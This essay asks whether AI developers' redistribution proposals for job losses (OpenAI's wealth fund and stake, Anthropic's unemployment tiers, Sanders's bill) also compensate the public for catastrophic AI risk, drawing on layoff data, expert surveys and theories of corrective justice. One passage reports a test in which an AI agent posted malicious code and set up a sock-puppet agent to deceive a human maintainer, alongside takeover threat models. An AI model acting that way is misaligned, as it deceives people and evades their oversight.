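# Redistribution for AI job losses and compensation for catastrophic AI risk: one debt or two?

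## Job losses and catastrophe as two effects of AI development

Redistribution and compensation for artificial intelligence (AI) are ways of paying the public, in cash or in a share of AI's wealth, for the harms and risks of AI development. Two dominate the discussion. AI can replace workers or lower their pay. It may also, according to many researchers and several of the companies building it, kill very large numbers of people or end human control over the future. AI developers (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable systems) have proposed or funded several ways to share the proceeds, mostly to address job losses. Whether such a scheme could also compensate people for the risk of catastrophe is a separate question. It is easily overlooked because a payment to everyone from AI profits can seem to cover everything AI does to them.

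A job lost to AI has already harmed a particular person, while everyone faces the risk of a catastrophe that may never happen.

### How AI takes work, and how much it has taken

Most jobs are bundles of tasks. Staff in an insurer's claims department read forms, check them against policies, write letters and argue with unhappy customers. Once software can do the reading, the checking and most of the letters, the same staff can handle more claims. The insurer can then either take on more business or do the same amount with fewer people. It can reduce staff through layoffs or by leaving vacancies unfilled, and those who stay may get smaller raises because they have less bargaining power. *Job displacement* means the loss of work or wages, in any of these forms, because AI does the work instead.

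Layoffs are the easiest part to count. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that employers hire to help dismissed staff find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce each month and records the reasons they give. Its December 3 release, *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), put November's total at 75,321, up 71% from October. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of November's cuts and for 142,393 since January, according to the same count as reported by the Chinese financial news site 中财网 in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Earlier figures come from BenefitsPRO's *US job cuts soar 54% to highest level since 2020* (2025) and, for the peak in May, from IANS's *AI becomes top cause of US job cuts in 2026* (2026).

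| Period | All announced US job cuts | Cuts that employers attributed to AI | AI's share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | under 5% | BenefitsPRO |
| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% | Blumenfeld; 中财网 |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | nearly 40% | Blumenfeld; IANS |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% | Blumenfeld; 中财网 |

AI's share of announced job cuts more than quadrupled in a year, partly because employers announced far fewer cuts for other reasons in 2026. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have been about 12%. The AI cuts were also unevenly spread over the year. Employers attributed 87,714 cuts to AI by the end of May, but only another 33,700 or so from June to October. The mix of employers blaming AI also changed in November. Technology companies had led earlier in the year, but Andy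 Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, pointed to makers of consumer products and to insurers, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

Even the full 2026 figure is less than 0.1% of the roughly 160 million jobs in the United States. But the count is a poor measure of displacement because it overcounts in some ways and undercounts in others.

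The count can be too high because it includes cuts that are only planned. Procter & Gamble, one of November's large entries, intends to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and some of those people will presumably retire or leave before they are dismissed. Employers also supply the reason for each cut themselves. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back*, notes that some "AI-related" cuts only free up money to spend on AI, so no machine has taken over the work. She also describes employers who changed their minds. The payments company Klarna resumed recruiting human customer service staff, and Ford hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI quality-control tools fell short.

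The layoff count can understate the losses because it leaves out people who are harmed without being laid off, such as graduates who can't find work, freelance translators whose rates fall and clerks whose pay stays flat. It also covers only the United States. Leaving out graduates may matter a good deal, since the research that 中财网 summarises finds no mass unemployment from AI so far but a heavier effect on people early in their careers.

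Broader labour statistics don't settle the matter either. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4% (AP, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). New claims for unemployment benefit dropped to 181,000, the lowest since 1969 (24/7 Wall St., *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI*, 2026). AI also creates jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compared Goldman Sachs's figure of 208,000 cuts blamed on AI with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centers. That is good news for the economy as a whole, but it doesn't help the insurance clerk unless she gets one of the construction jobs.

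AI is displacing some workers, though probably not very many yet. Nobody has a reliable list of who they are, which makes it difficult to pay them.

### What counts as a catastrophe, and how likely experts think it is

*Catastrophic AI risk* is the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People might deliberately cause such a catastrophe by using AI to build weapons or attack vital computer systems. AI systems might also cause one by pursuing goals that nobody meant them to have.

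The worry about unintended goals starts with how developers train these systems. Paul Christiano, a researcher who led work at OpenAI on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), invented a widely used method there called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward answers that score well. But an answer can score well without being helpful, and a capable enough system can learn to pursue the score. Christiano illustrated this with a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which Field (2026) recounts in *'Sock puppets'*. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to a public software site to complete its task. When a human maintainer got in the way, it set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code. Nothing catastrophic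 followed, but the fear is that a system people can no longer catch or switch off will behave the same way.

Nobody can measure the probability of an event like that by counting past cases, so the available numbers are expert judgements. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is one of the larger recent efforts to gather them. It is a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts rated how severe the harm from each of 24 AI risks would be over the next five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

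The study defined "catastrophic" as harm on the scale of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible damage to civilisation such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level by late 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are. Among the most severe risks, the highest estimate was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, including deception, weapons design and spreading copies of themselves. The panel still put five risks above 10% in a scenario with practical safety measures in place.

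As Saeri and colleagues point out, these figures are averages of what people believe, not observed frequencies. The study also gives a single probability for events as different as a million deaths and a $100 billion loss, so an expert who assigned 20% may have been picturing an expensive cyberattack. For comparison, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an earlier exercise that the study cites, forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

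One of the five risks that stayed above 10% is "inequality & unemployment". If a million workers each lost $100,000 in lifetime earnings to AI, the $100 billion total would reach the study's financial threshold for catastrophe even if nobody died. The study's definition of catastrophe is therefore broader than the definition of catastrophic AI risk above, which excludes financial loss. Keeping the narrower definition avoids counting job losses on both sides of the comparison.

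The panel also judged that AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable, and that responsibility for acting lay mainly with the developers of general-purpose AI and with governments, regulators and standards bodies. An argument for payment would probably begin with that responsibility, but being responsible for reducing a risk does not by itself mean owing money for it.

Christiano's own estimate is far more alarming. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", with meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months, Field reports. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and running the world the way people run it now, with anyone who tried to stop them as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying it is reasonably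 likely that many people would die during the change or soon after it. When asked for a number a week later, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

That is a much grimmer view than the panel's, since it concerns a worse event in a fifth of the time. It is also only one man's judgement. On the other hand, the Delphi experts answered in late 2025, before a year of very fast progress, and Christiano now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation (he stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen), so he is hardly an outsider hostile to the industry. Whichever estimate is better, even a 1% chance that a private project kills or permanently disempowers everyone is far more risk than most people would accept from a nearby factory.

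### What someone might owe for each

Compensation and redistribution are easy to confuse because both give people money. *Compensation* makes up for a particular loss or wrong. It goes to whoever suffered the loss, and the size of the loss determines the size of the payment. *Redistribution* transfers money with the aim of making the overall division of income or wealth fairer, regardless of who caused that division. A driver who pays for a fence he knocked down is compensating its owner. A tax that funds pensions redistributes money, and pensioners don't have to show that any taxpayer harmed them.

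The *displacement debt* is whatever someone owes people because they lost work or pay to AI. The *risk debt* is whatever someone owes people for exposing them to catastrophic AI risk, whether or not the catastrophe ever happens. Either debt could be zero. Workers regularly lose jobs without anyone owing them damages, and many people would say that nothing is owed for a danger that never comes to pass.

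### The chemical works

Suppose a chemical works employs 400 people in a town of 10,000. The owners install automated machinery and lay off 200 workers, paying each $50,000 in severance, or $10 million in total. The works also keeps a store of explosives at the edge of the town, which the owners built without asking the town. Its engineers estimate that the chance of an explosion is one in a thousand each year, and that an explosion would kill about 1,000 people. The store has never exploded.

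Does the severance pay settle anything with the neighbours?

A retired teacher who lives next to the explosives store never worked at the plant and receives nothing. A dismissed packer who lives in the next valley, well outside the blast range, receives $50,000. Another dismissed packer lives two streets from the store and receives the same $50,000, although he faces the risk of an explosion as well as the loss of his job.

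Suppose the owners instead pay no severance and spend the $10 million on sending $1,000 to every resident of the town, with a letter about sharing the benefits of automation. The teacher now gets a cheque, and she might reasonably feel that the owners have done something for her. She might also notice that they don't mention the explosives in the letter, and that her cheque would have been the same if the explosives had been stored fifty miles away.

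The example differs from AI in two important ways. First, everyone is exposed to an AI catastrophe, including the owners and their families, so nobody corresponds to the commuter. Second, the owners of the works could have kept the new machines and moved the explosives, because automation and storage were separate decisions. With AI the two are harder to separate, because general skill at planning and writing software makes a system useful to an employer and can also make it dangerous. In a closer analogy, the new machines would run on the explosive, so that a single decision eliminated the packers' jobs, put the teacher at risk, and produced the profits from which the owners pay everyone.

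There are two possible answers to whether redistribution for lost jobs can also compensate people for catastrophic risk. One is that there is a single debt. On this view, AI development is one project that imposes several kinds of burden on the public to produce one stream of gains, and a large enough share of those gains settles the debt, whatever the stated purpose of the payment. The other is that there are two debts, owed for different reasons, to different people, in different amounts and at different times. A developer could then pay every displaced worker in full and still owe full compensation for the risk.

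## What developers have offered, and what they say the money is for

AI developers and their chief executives have been proposing ways to share the wealth from automation for about ten years. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has made most of them. Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, has published the most detailed proposal, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has made the vaguest. The table also includes a bill from Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator, because it would force the companies to hand over ten times what OpenAI has reportedly offered.

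| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would receive | What would set off the payment | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's support for a basic income (2016) | Not specified | Everyone | Technology eliminating jobs | A cash trial, which ended in 2023 |
| Altman's share levy (2021) | Large companies and landowners | US adults | Nothing in particular; it would be yearly | An essay |
| Musk's "universal high income" (2023) | Not specified | Everyone | AI doing nearly all work | Remarks |
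| Altman's universal basic compute (May 2024) | An AI developer, in computing power | Everyone | Not specified | A remark |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund (April 2026) | Left for governments and AI companies to settle | Every citizen | Investment returns | A policy idea, followed by small research grants |
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Mostly government, perhaps through new taxes on AI | Workers first, possibly everyone later | Unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, or above historical peaks | A proposal to the US government |
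| Sanders's bill (June 2026) | Large AI companies, in shares | Everyone in the United States | The bill becoming law | Introduced, with little chance in a Republican Congress |
| OpenAI's 5% stake (July 2026) | OpenAI, and other developers if they agree | The US public, through a fund | A deal with the government | Very preliminary talks as of July |
| Research money (2026) | The OpenAI Foundation ($250 million) and Anthropic ($200 million) | Mainly researchers and organisations running pilots | Nothing | Committed |

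### From cash to computing power

In January 2016 Altman was running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in young technology companies. He announced that it would pay for a study of *universal basic income* (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, regardless of their means or whether they work. He wanted the study because he expected technology to keep eliminating traditional jobs while creating enormous new wealth, and he was fairly confident that some national version of a basic income would follow.

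In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman proposed a national fund that would distribute money and shares to American adults. Companies above a certain size would pay the fund 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, and landowners would pay a similar levy in cash. Altman argued that as machines did more of the work, income would shift from people who earn wages to people who own assets. Taxes on wages would then raise less and less, so he wanted the public to own some of the capital.

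In May 2024 he floated a different idea, *universal basic compute*, on the *All-In* podcast. Everyone would get a slice of the computing power that runs a future AI model, and could use it, sell it or give it to cancer researchers. He gave no amount or timetable. It would also be an awkward way to support people who have lost their jobs, because they would have to sell their slices to pay the rent, probably in the same month as many others.

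Musk has been less specific. In November 2023 he told Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, that AI would eventually be able to do every job and that people would have a "universal high income" instead of a basic one. He repeated the phrase in Paris the following May, but did not say either time who would pay or how much. He seemed to assume that goods would become so plentiful that this would hardly matter, so his remarks are closer to a forecast than an offer.

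### What three years of cash did

The study that Altman announced in 2016 became one of the largest trials of unconditional cash in the United States. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that grew out of Y Combinator's research arm, ran it from November 2020 to October 2023. The researchers enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, all from low-income households, whose incomes averaged just under $30,000 a year. They chose 1,000 participants by lottery to receive $1,000 a month for three years. The other 2,000 received $50 a month and were the comparison group. Participants did not have to work, look for work or account for the money.

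The economist Eva Vivalt and her co-authors studied how the money affected work. In the first version of their paper, from 2024, recipients' income excluding the transfers was about $1,500 a year lower than the comparison group's. Their labour market participation was 2 percentage points lower, and they worked about 1.3 hours a week less. The effects are larger in the revised version, where income was about $2,000 a year lower, participation was 3.9 points lower, and recipients worked one to two fewer hours a week. Their partners cut their hours by about as much.

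Recipients still came out well ahead. They got $11,400 a year more from the trial than the comparison group did, and the $2,000 fall in their other income offset about 18 cents of each extra dollar. They spent most of the time they freed up on leisure. The researchers asked detailed questions about job quality to see whether extra cash lets people hold out for better work, and they found no improvement. They also found no significant increase in education or training, except perhaps among the youngest participants.

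Companion papers by the same team covered spending and health. Recipients spent at least $300 a month more than the comparison group, with the biggest increases in housing, food and cars, and they were more likely to move home. They saved more but also borrowed more, so their net worth hardly changed. In the first year they reported much less stress and fewer problems affording food, but those gains then faded. Recipients used more hospital and emergency care, and their medical spending rose by about $20 a month, but neither surveys nor blood tests showed any improvement in physical health. By the second year the researchers could rule out even very small improvements in mental health.

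Accounts differ on who paid for the trial, including how much OpenAI gave. The press usually reports that about $60 million was raised in total, with about $14 million from Altman personally. On those figures, Altman covered a little under a quarter of the cost, so calling it "Sam Altman's trial" overstates his share.

The trial is useful but limited evidence about displaced workers. It suggests that regular cash lets people spend more on necessities without leading most of them to stop working, but that cash alone doesn't move people into better jobs or retraining. However, OpenResearch chose participants because they had low incomes, not because they had lost work to automation, and there were still plenty of jobs that people could do. If a clerk lost a $60,000 salary to AI, $1,000 a month would replace a fifth of it, and she might have no job to wait for if software had taken over most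 office work. The trial also paid only 1,000 people scattered across two states, so it can't show how paying everyone would affect rents, prices or wages.

The trial provides no evidence about payment for catastrophic risk, and it wasn't designed to. Both groups lived with the same risk from AI, whatever it was, so comparing them can't show whether $1,000 a month makes up for it. Participants agreed to take part in a study of cash payments, and the researchers didn't present the money as payment for a danger or ask whether they would accept a danger in exchange for it.

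### OpenAI's twenty ideas

OpenAI returned to the subject as a company on April 6, 2026, with the paper "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age". OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* divides the paper's contents into eleven ideas about an "open economy" and nine about a "resilient society".

The Public Wealth Fund belongs to the economic half. It would invest in AI companies and in other firms that adopt AI, and it could pay the returns directly to every citizen, including people who own no shares. OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out the financing. Altman had already suggested an answer elsewhere, as Gardels points out in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, but OpenAI didn't adopt his yearly levy of 2.5% paid in shares.

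OpenAI proposed the fund alongside several measures more directly about wages. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, it called for higher taxes on capital gains at the top, corporate taxes on lasting profits from AI and "taxes related to automated labor", so that programmes such as Social Security would still have money if wages shrank. Unemployment benefits, emergency cash and training vouchers would expand automatically once signs of disruption crossed set thresholds, and would end when conditions settled. Employers and unions would try a 32-hour week at full pay.

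These measures would reach different people at different times. The automatic benefits would go to people who lost work during widespread job losses. The fund would pay a surgeon with a secure job as much as a laid-off clerk, and it would pay both the most in years when AI companies did best. If AI replaced many workers but competition kept developers' profits low, the fund would pay the clerk less when he needed it more.

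The follow-up has been modest. In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and invited others to develop them. More than 400 people and organisations responded. In August it chose 14 projects, which will share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for its models, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The projects run for six months and will report in 2027.

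One of the 14 projects is relevant to the difficulty of identifying displaced workers. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, will design a "livelihood insurance" that pays out when a whole occupation changes. A translator whose rates had collapsed, for example, wouldn't have to prove that a particular client had replaced her with a particular model. Other projects deal with dangerous AI, including one on how to detect and respond to AI systems that improve themselves out of human control. None of the 14 projects examines whether developers should pay people for living with that danger.

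### Anthropic's three levels of unemployment

Anthropic (2026) took a more conditional approach in its June economic policy framework. It recommends different measures to the US government depending on how bad the labour market gets, with the unemployment rate as the main trigger.

At about 5% unemployment, Anthropic would have the government give people investment accounts that could hold shares in AI companies. The United States has already created similar accounts for children. Anthropic would extend them first to young adults entering work and workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, then to all working-age adults. The government would also offer wage insurance, training grants, job-matching help, and tax credits for companies that reassign staff instead of dismissing them. At about 10%, longer unemployment benefits would start automatically in every state. People who had used up their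 benefits or never found a first job could get monthly payments for basic needs. Anthropic would also support rules that slow the replacement of workers, if they apply to every firm.

Anthropic thinks that if unemployment rose above its historical peaks, the country might need a basic income, a national wealth fund or part-ownership of AI companies by workers. Possible sources of money include higher taxes on capital gains or consumption and a levy on AI use, which could be based on computing power, revenue or tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process). Anthropic presents these as candidates for study and says it isn't ready to advocate any of them.

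If the clerk lost her $60,000 job and found another at $45,000, wage insurance would pay her some or all of the $15,000 difference for a limited time. This looks much like compensation because the payment depends on her loss. But the government would fund it, so the developer whose software replaced her would pay only through whatever taxes it owed.

Anthropic's plan would tie payments to individual losses while displacement was mild, but not once it was severe. In the highest tier, Anthropic wants long-term benefits to converge on a common floor, because paying people according to what they used to earn becomes harder to justify after years without work. An architect who once made $150,000 and a cashier who made $30,000 would end up with similar cheques.

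The unemployment rate is also a doubtful trigger. It was 4% in November 2026, below even the lowest of the three levels, though employers blamed AI for nearly 21,000 job cuts announced that month. It also rises in recessions unrelated to AI, and it leaves out translators whose rates fall and graduates who give up looking for work. Anthropic recognises part of this problem and recommends also watching wages, underemployment and labour's share of national income.

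Anthropic says it is willing to pay its "fair share" and that AI companies have an obligation to spread the gains if they earn transformative returns. That obligation depends on how much the companies earn, regardless of the harm they have done. A developer that put half a million people out of work but went bankrupt before earning such returns would not have this obligation.

### Five per cent or fifty

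By the summer of 2026 the discussion had moved from cash towards public ownership. Altman had been privately pitching a government stake to the Trump administration well before Sanders publicly took up the idea, according to a June report in Fortune (2026). President Trump liked the idea and said a stake would make Americans partners in the AI revolution and "make 'em rich", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). People in the industry were then talking about stakes of 1% to 5%.

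Sanders introduced his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, paid in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call (2026). Firms that also have other businesses, such as Google, would have to split off their AI businesses. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage and vote the shares.

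*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5% annual dividend from the fund would pay everyone in the country more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion and the United States has about 340 million people. Sen. Bernie Sanders' promise that the companies would bear any losses is less convincing. A fund that owns half the shares bears half the loss when their value falls, even if the government paid nothing for them.

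Two weeks later the Financial Times reported OpenAI's own offer to donate 5% of its shares to a public fund, with other developers doing the same. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) based that figure on OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March. Altman was by then arguing that a financial interest in OpenAI was the best way to share the gains from AI. His 2021 plan had already proposed paying people partly in shares, but his emphasis has changed since then, and people have described this as a turn away from basic income.

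Forty-two billion dollars comes to about $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 5% a year, as Sanders assumes for his, each person would get about $6 of that annually. Even if every company covered by the Sanders bill gave 5%, the yearly payment would be only about $100 per person. Altman's own earlier proposal was much more generous. Its 2.5% annual levy on OpenAI would have matched the entire 5% donation within two years, and then continued.

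The offer was not yet a firm commitment when the talks became public in July. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) cited a source who described the talks as very preliminary, and added that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. According to Tom's Hardware, none of the other developers had indicated that they would take part. The shares' voting rights were also unclear. A government that owns part of a developer may regulate it differently.

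Neither plan is mainly about the people AI puts out of work. Sanders mentions threats to jobs, but his main argument is that the public should share in the wealth from AI because developers built it from the collective knowledge of humanity and the creative work of tens of millions of people. That argument would apply equally if AI put no one out of work. Fortune (2026) noted in a July analysis that owning shares would not by itself make the companies pay for the disruption they cause. Congress would still have to decide how to use the income, and it could spend all of it on things unrelated to job losses, such as roads.

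### The money already committed

Developers have committed much smaller sums, mostly for finding out what to do. Siddarth and Zaremba, in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, announced an initial $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The money will pay for better measurement of AI's economic effects, help for workers and communities during the transition, and the design of longer-term schemes such as wealth funds and taxes on exceptional profits. The foundation promised to announce its first initiatives "later this year".

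Anthropic committed $200 million to a research fund that will test and evaluate public policies, and $150 million to a national fellowship programme for people early in their careers, according to its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The company also said it was willing to help pay for the policies it recommends, including ones private firms don't normally finance, but gave no figure.

Some of this money may reach displaced workers through pilots. Good evidence could also be worth far more than it costs if it improves a programme that spends hundreds of billions. The OpenResearch trial, for example, contradicted some hopeful guesses about what cash does. Still, $450 million is about $1.30 per person in the US. Nobody at either organisation has presented the money as settling what the companies owe, so it would be unfair to judge it by that standard.

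### How the same companies propose to deal with catastrophe

The developers haven't ignored catastrophic risk while writing about jobs. They discuss it in the same documents and propose entirely different remedies for it.

OpenAI's paper treats sharing prosperity and mitigating risks as separate principles. The risks it lists include the misuse of AI in biology and cyberattacks, and the loss of control over powerful systems. It warns that people will be harmed without effective mitigation. The half of the paper about resilience proposes remedies. Outside auditors would examine the few models that pose national security risks, both before and after release. Companies would report accidents and near-misses to a public authority so that others could learn from them. Governments and developers would prepare plans to contain a dangerous model that had leaked or begun copying itself. None of the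 twenty ideas OpenAI lists would give governments the power to block a model's release.

Amodei does call for that power. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* appeared alongside Anthropic's economic framework and covers five subjects: public safety, the economy, scientific progress, civil liberties and relations between countries. He discusses catastrophe under public safety, writing that AI could help produce biological weapons that threaten millions of people, and that AI systems acting on their own could in extreme cases threaten humanity.

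Amodei wants the government to regulate the most powerful models as it does airliners. Qualified outsiders would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly. Amodei adds that tougher measures may become necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

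Amodei discusses payments to the public when he writes about the economy. He supports wage insurance and incentives to keep people employed, and says that long-term income support for a large part of the workforce will probably be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for human labour. He mentions two possible forms of income support, a basic income, which taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for, and investment accounts for everyone. He never suggests that people should receive this support because developers have put their lives at risk.

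Anthropic calls its safety and economic proposals "two sides of the same challenge", meaning steering the technology and preparing society for its effects. Only the economic proposals include money for the public, so the phrase offers limited support for the idea of a single debt.

The Sanders bill comes closest to combining the two. Sanders says Americans must be able to slow AI down, and the commission could use its votes to block company decisions that would hurt them. A single transfer of shares would thus give the public both an income and some control. But Sanders offers the dividend as the public's return on a shared resource, not as payment for having been in danger.

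Who would get the money also suggests that these proposals are meant to address job losses rather than catastrophic risk. Catastrophic AI risk falls on everyone alive, yet the national schemes would pay only Americans, and Anthropic's investment accounts would also exclude retired Americans. Excluding retired people makes sense for a policy about work, since they have no jobs to lose, but it would make little sense as compensation for a risk to their lives. None of the proposals would adjust payments according to how dangerous AI is.

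Anthropic and OpenAI both accept the idea of paying for some costs they impose on bystanders. Data centers can raise electricity prices for nearby households. Amodei says AI companies should cover those increases, and Anthropic has pledged to do so. OpenAI likewise wants data centers to pay their own way on energy. In these cases, the payment depends on the cost the company imposes on households. Neither company's proposals apply that reasoning to the risk of catastrophe.

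It is reasonable to put prevention first for catastrophic risk, because money can compensate a household for a higher electricity bill but can't compensate people who have died. But audits and release controls reduce only future risk. They give people nothing for the risk they have already run, or for whatever risk remains once the controls are in place. The developers may believe they owe nothing for that, or they may never have considered it, since they wrote these documents to influence legislation and had no particular reason to list their moral debts.

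### Are the offers public relations?

Many critics doubt that the developers mean what they propose. Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at Cambridge, calls OpenAI's paper marketing copy presented as policy. *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares the paper with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required outside audits, incident reports and safety plans for the most advanced models. OpenAI opposed the bill and lobbied the governor to veto it, which he did. Two years later, OpenAI itself recommended audits and incident reports. Salvaggio allows that OpenAI may have objected to a single state making the rules or to details of the bill. Amodei says he had mixed feelings about the bill.

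Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, made a related criticism. He argued that OpenAI's ideas would require huge political changes that won't happen merely because a company publishes them, and that this makes the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". Sharon Goldman (2026) reported his remarks in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'*, along with those of Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation. Calvin thought the paper was a real improvement on OpenAI's earlier ones and liked some of its safety proposals. He also pointed out that OpenAI executives were backing a political fund, Leading the Future, that had attacked the sponsor of a New York AI safety law.

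Some investors also criticised the 5% stake, telling Axios that it looked like a publicity stunt meant to make the public feel included in the boom just as AI threatens their jobs. One who holds shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it more of a "political move" to win favour with the administration. The timing gave some grounds for suspicion, because the White House was then deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models.

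OpenAI says technology companies shouldn't make these choices alone, and it presents its grants to independent organisations as a way for others to test and challenge its ideas. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, had asked for something similar, saying the conversation shouldn't end with the company that started it. A million dollars in cash is a small response from a company worth $852 billion, though it's better than nothing.

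Amodei rejects what he says is a popular view in the industry, that AI has an image problem and needs better marketing. He writes that people worry about AI because its risks are real, and that developers have a duty to be open about them. He isn't replying directly to the charge of buying goodwill, but his essay fits that charge less well than OpenAI's paper does, because a company that only wanted to be liked would be unlikely to ask that the government be able to block its products. A sceptic could answer that strict testing rules may burden smaller rivals more than they burden Anthropic.

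The critics are probably right that goodwill is part of the motive, at least for the 5% stake. But a company that pays a worker what it owes her has still paid her, even if it did so for the publicity. The more serious weakness is that nearly all of these offers are still voluntary, conditional or unfunded. If OpenAI dropped its 5% offer, no American would have a claim to the $125.

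## How compensation differs from redistribution, and which of them displaced workers are owed

A worker whose contract promises severance can sue if it isn't paid, but nobody can sue OpenAI for a share of a fund it has only discussed. The insurance clerk who lost her job to software falls between these cases, because she has suffered a real loss that no contract covers. Whether anyone owes her money, and what kind of payment would settle the matter, depends on the old distinction between corrective and distributive justice.

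### Dividing things up and putting things right

Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* distinguishes the fair sharing of common goods from the repair of wrongs between individuals. Philosophers now call the first distributive justice and the second corrective justice.

Distributive justice applies when people divide something they hold in common, such as money or public honours. Aristotle thought each share should be proportional to the merit of its recipient. If two partners put $30,000 and $10,000 into a business that then earns $8,000, they should take $6,000 and $2,000. He noted that people disagree about what counts as merit. Democrats based it on the status of free citizen, while supporters of oligarchy based it on wealth or noble birth.

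Corrective justice applies when one person has wronged another, and their merit doesn't matter. If the smaller partner steals $500 from the larger one, he must give back $500, and he would owe the same amount if his victim were a scoundrel. Aristotle compared the judge to someone who finds a line cut into unequal parts, takes from the longer part whatever exceeds half, and adds it to the shorter.

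A judge can undo a theft by evening out the two parties' holdings, because the thief gains what the victim loses. Suppose a man and a woman have $100 each. If he steals $20 from her, they have $120 and $80, and the judge moves $20 back. But if he smashes something of hers worth $20, they have $100 and $80. Evening them out would leave both with $90, and she would still be $10 short. Aristotle noticed that "gain" is an odd word for what an attacker gets out of wounding someone, though he kept using it. The victim's loss is a safer measure of what she is owed. The same problem arises when AI replaces a $60,000 clerk, since the savings may be split among her employer, the software's developer and the employer's customers, leaving none of them with the full $60,000 for a judge to return.

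### Does compensation need a wrongdoer?

The philosopher Robert Goodin examined how the two kinds of payment fit together in "Compensation and Redistribution", a chapter in *Compensatory Justice* (Chapman, 1991). Compensation restores people's earlier positions and redistribution changes them, so a society that does both seems to be pursuing conflicting aims. Goodin thought the conflict would disappear once we understood why we compensate people.

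Compensation restores a victim's old position whether or not that position was fair. Courts award damages to rich and poor alike, and they don't check how a victim came by his property. John D. Rockefeller built Standard Oil by some dubious methods, but a vandal who sprays graffiti on its petrol pumps still owes the cost of cleaning them. Likewise, even if a just tax system would take another 10% of a rich man's income, a poor man may not steal it.

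We also compensate people when no one has done wrong. Workers' compensation and New Zealand's national accident scheme pay injured people regardless of fault. Goodin concluded that compensation protects reasonable expectations. People plan their lives assuming that things will stay much as they are. It is good that they can plan, and full, prompt and certain payment lets them carry on after an unexpected loss. A progressive income tax that everybody has known about for decades upsets few plans, so a society can redistribute and compensate at the same time.

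In *The Practice of Corrective Justice* (1995), the legal philosopher Jules Coleman kept wrongdoing central to corrective justice. He contrasted corrective justice with helping the victims of a hurricane, which may be a duty of everyone in the community even though nobody caused the storm. A duty of corrective justice falls only on the person responsible for someone else's wrongful loss. It requires a human act, a repair, and a relationship between the two parties that explains why one must compensate the other. If a man accidentally knocks a woman down in a crowded street, decency requires him to help her up, but he must cover her losses only if he acted wrongfully.

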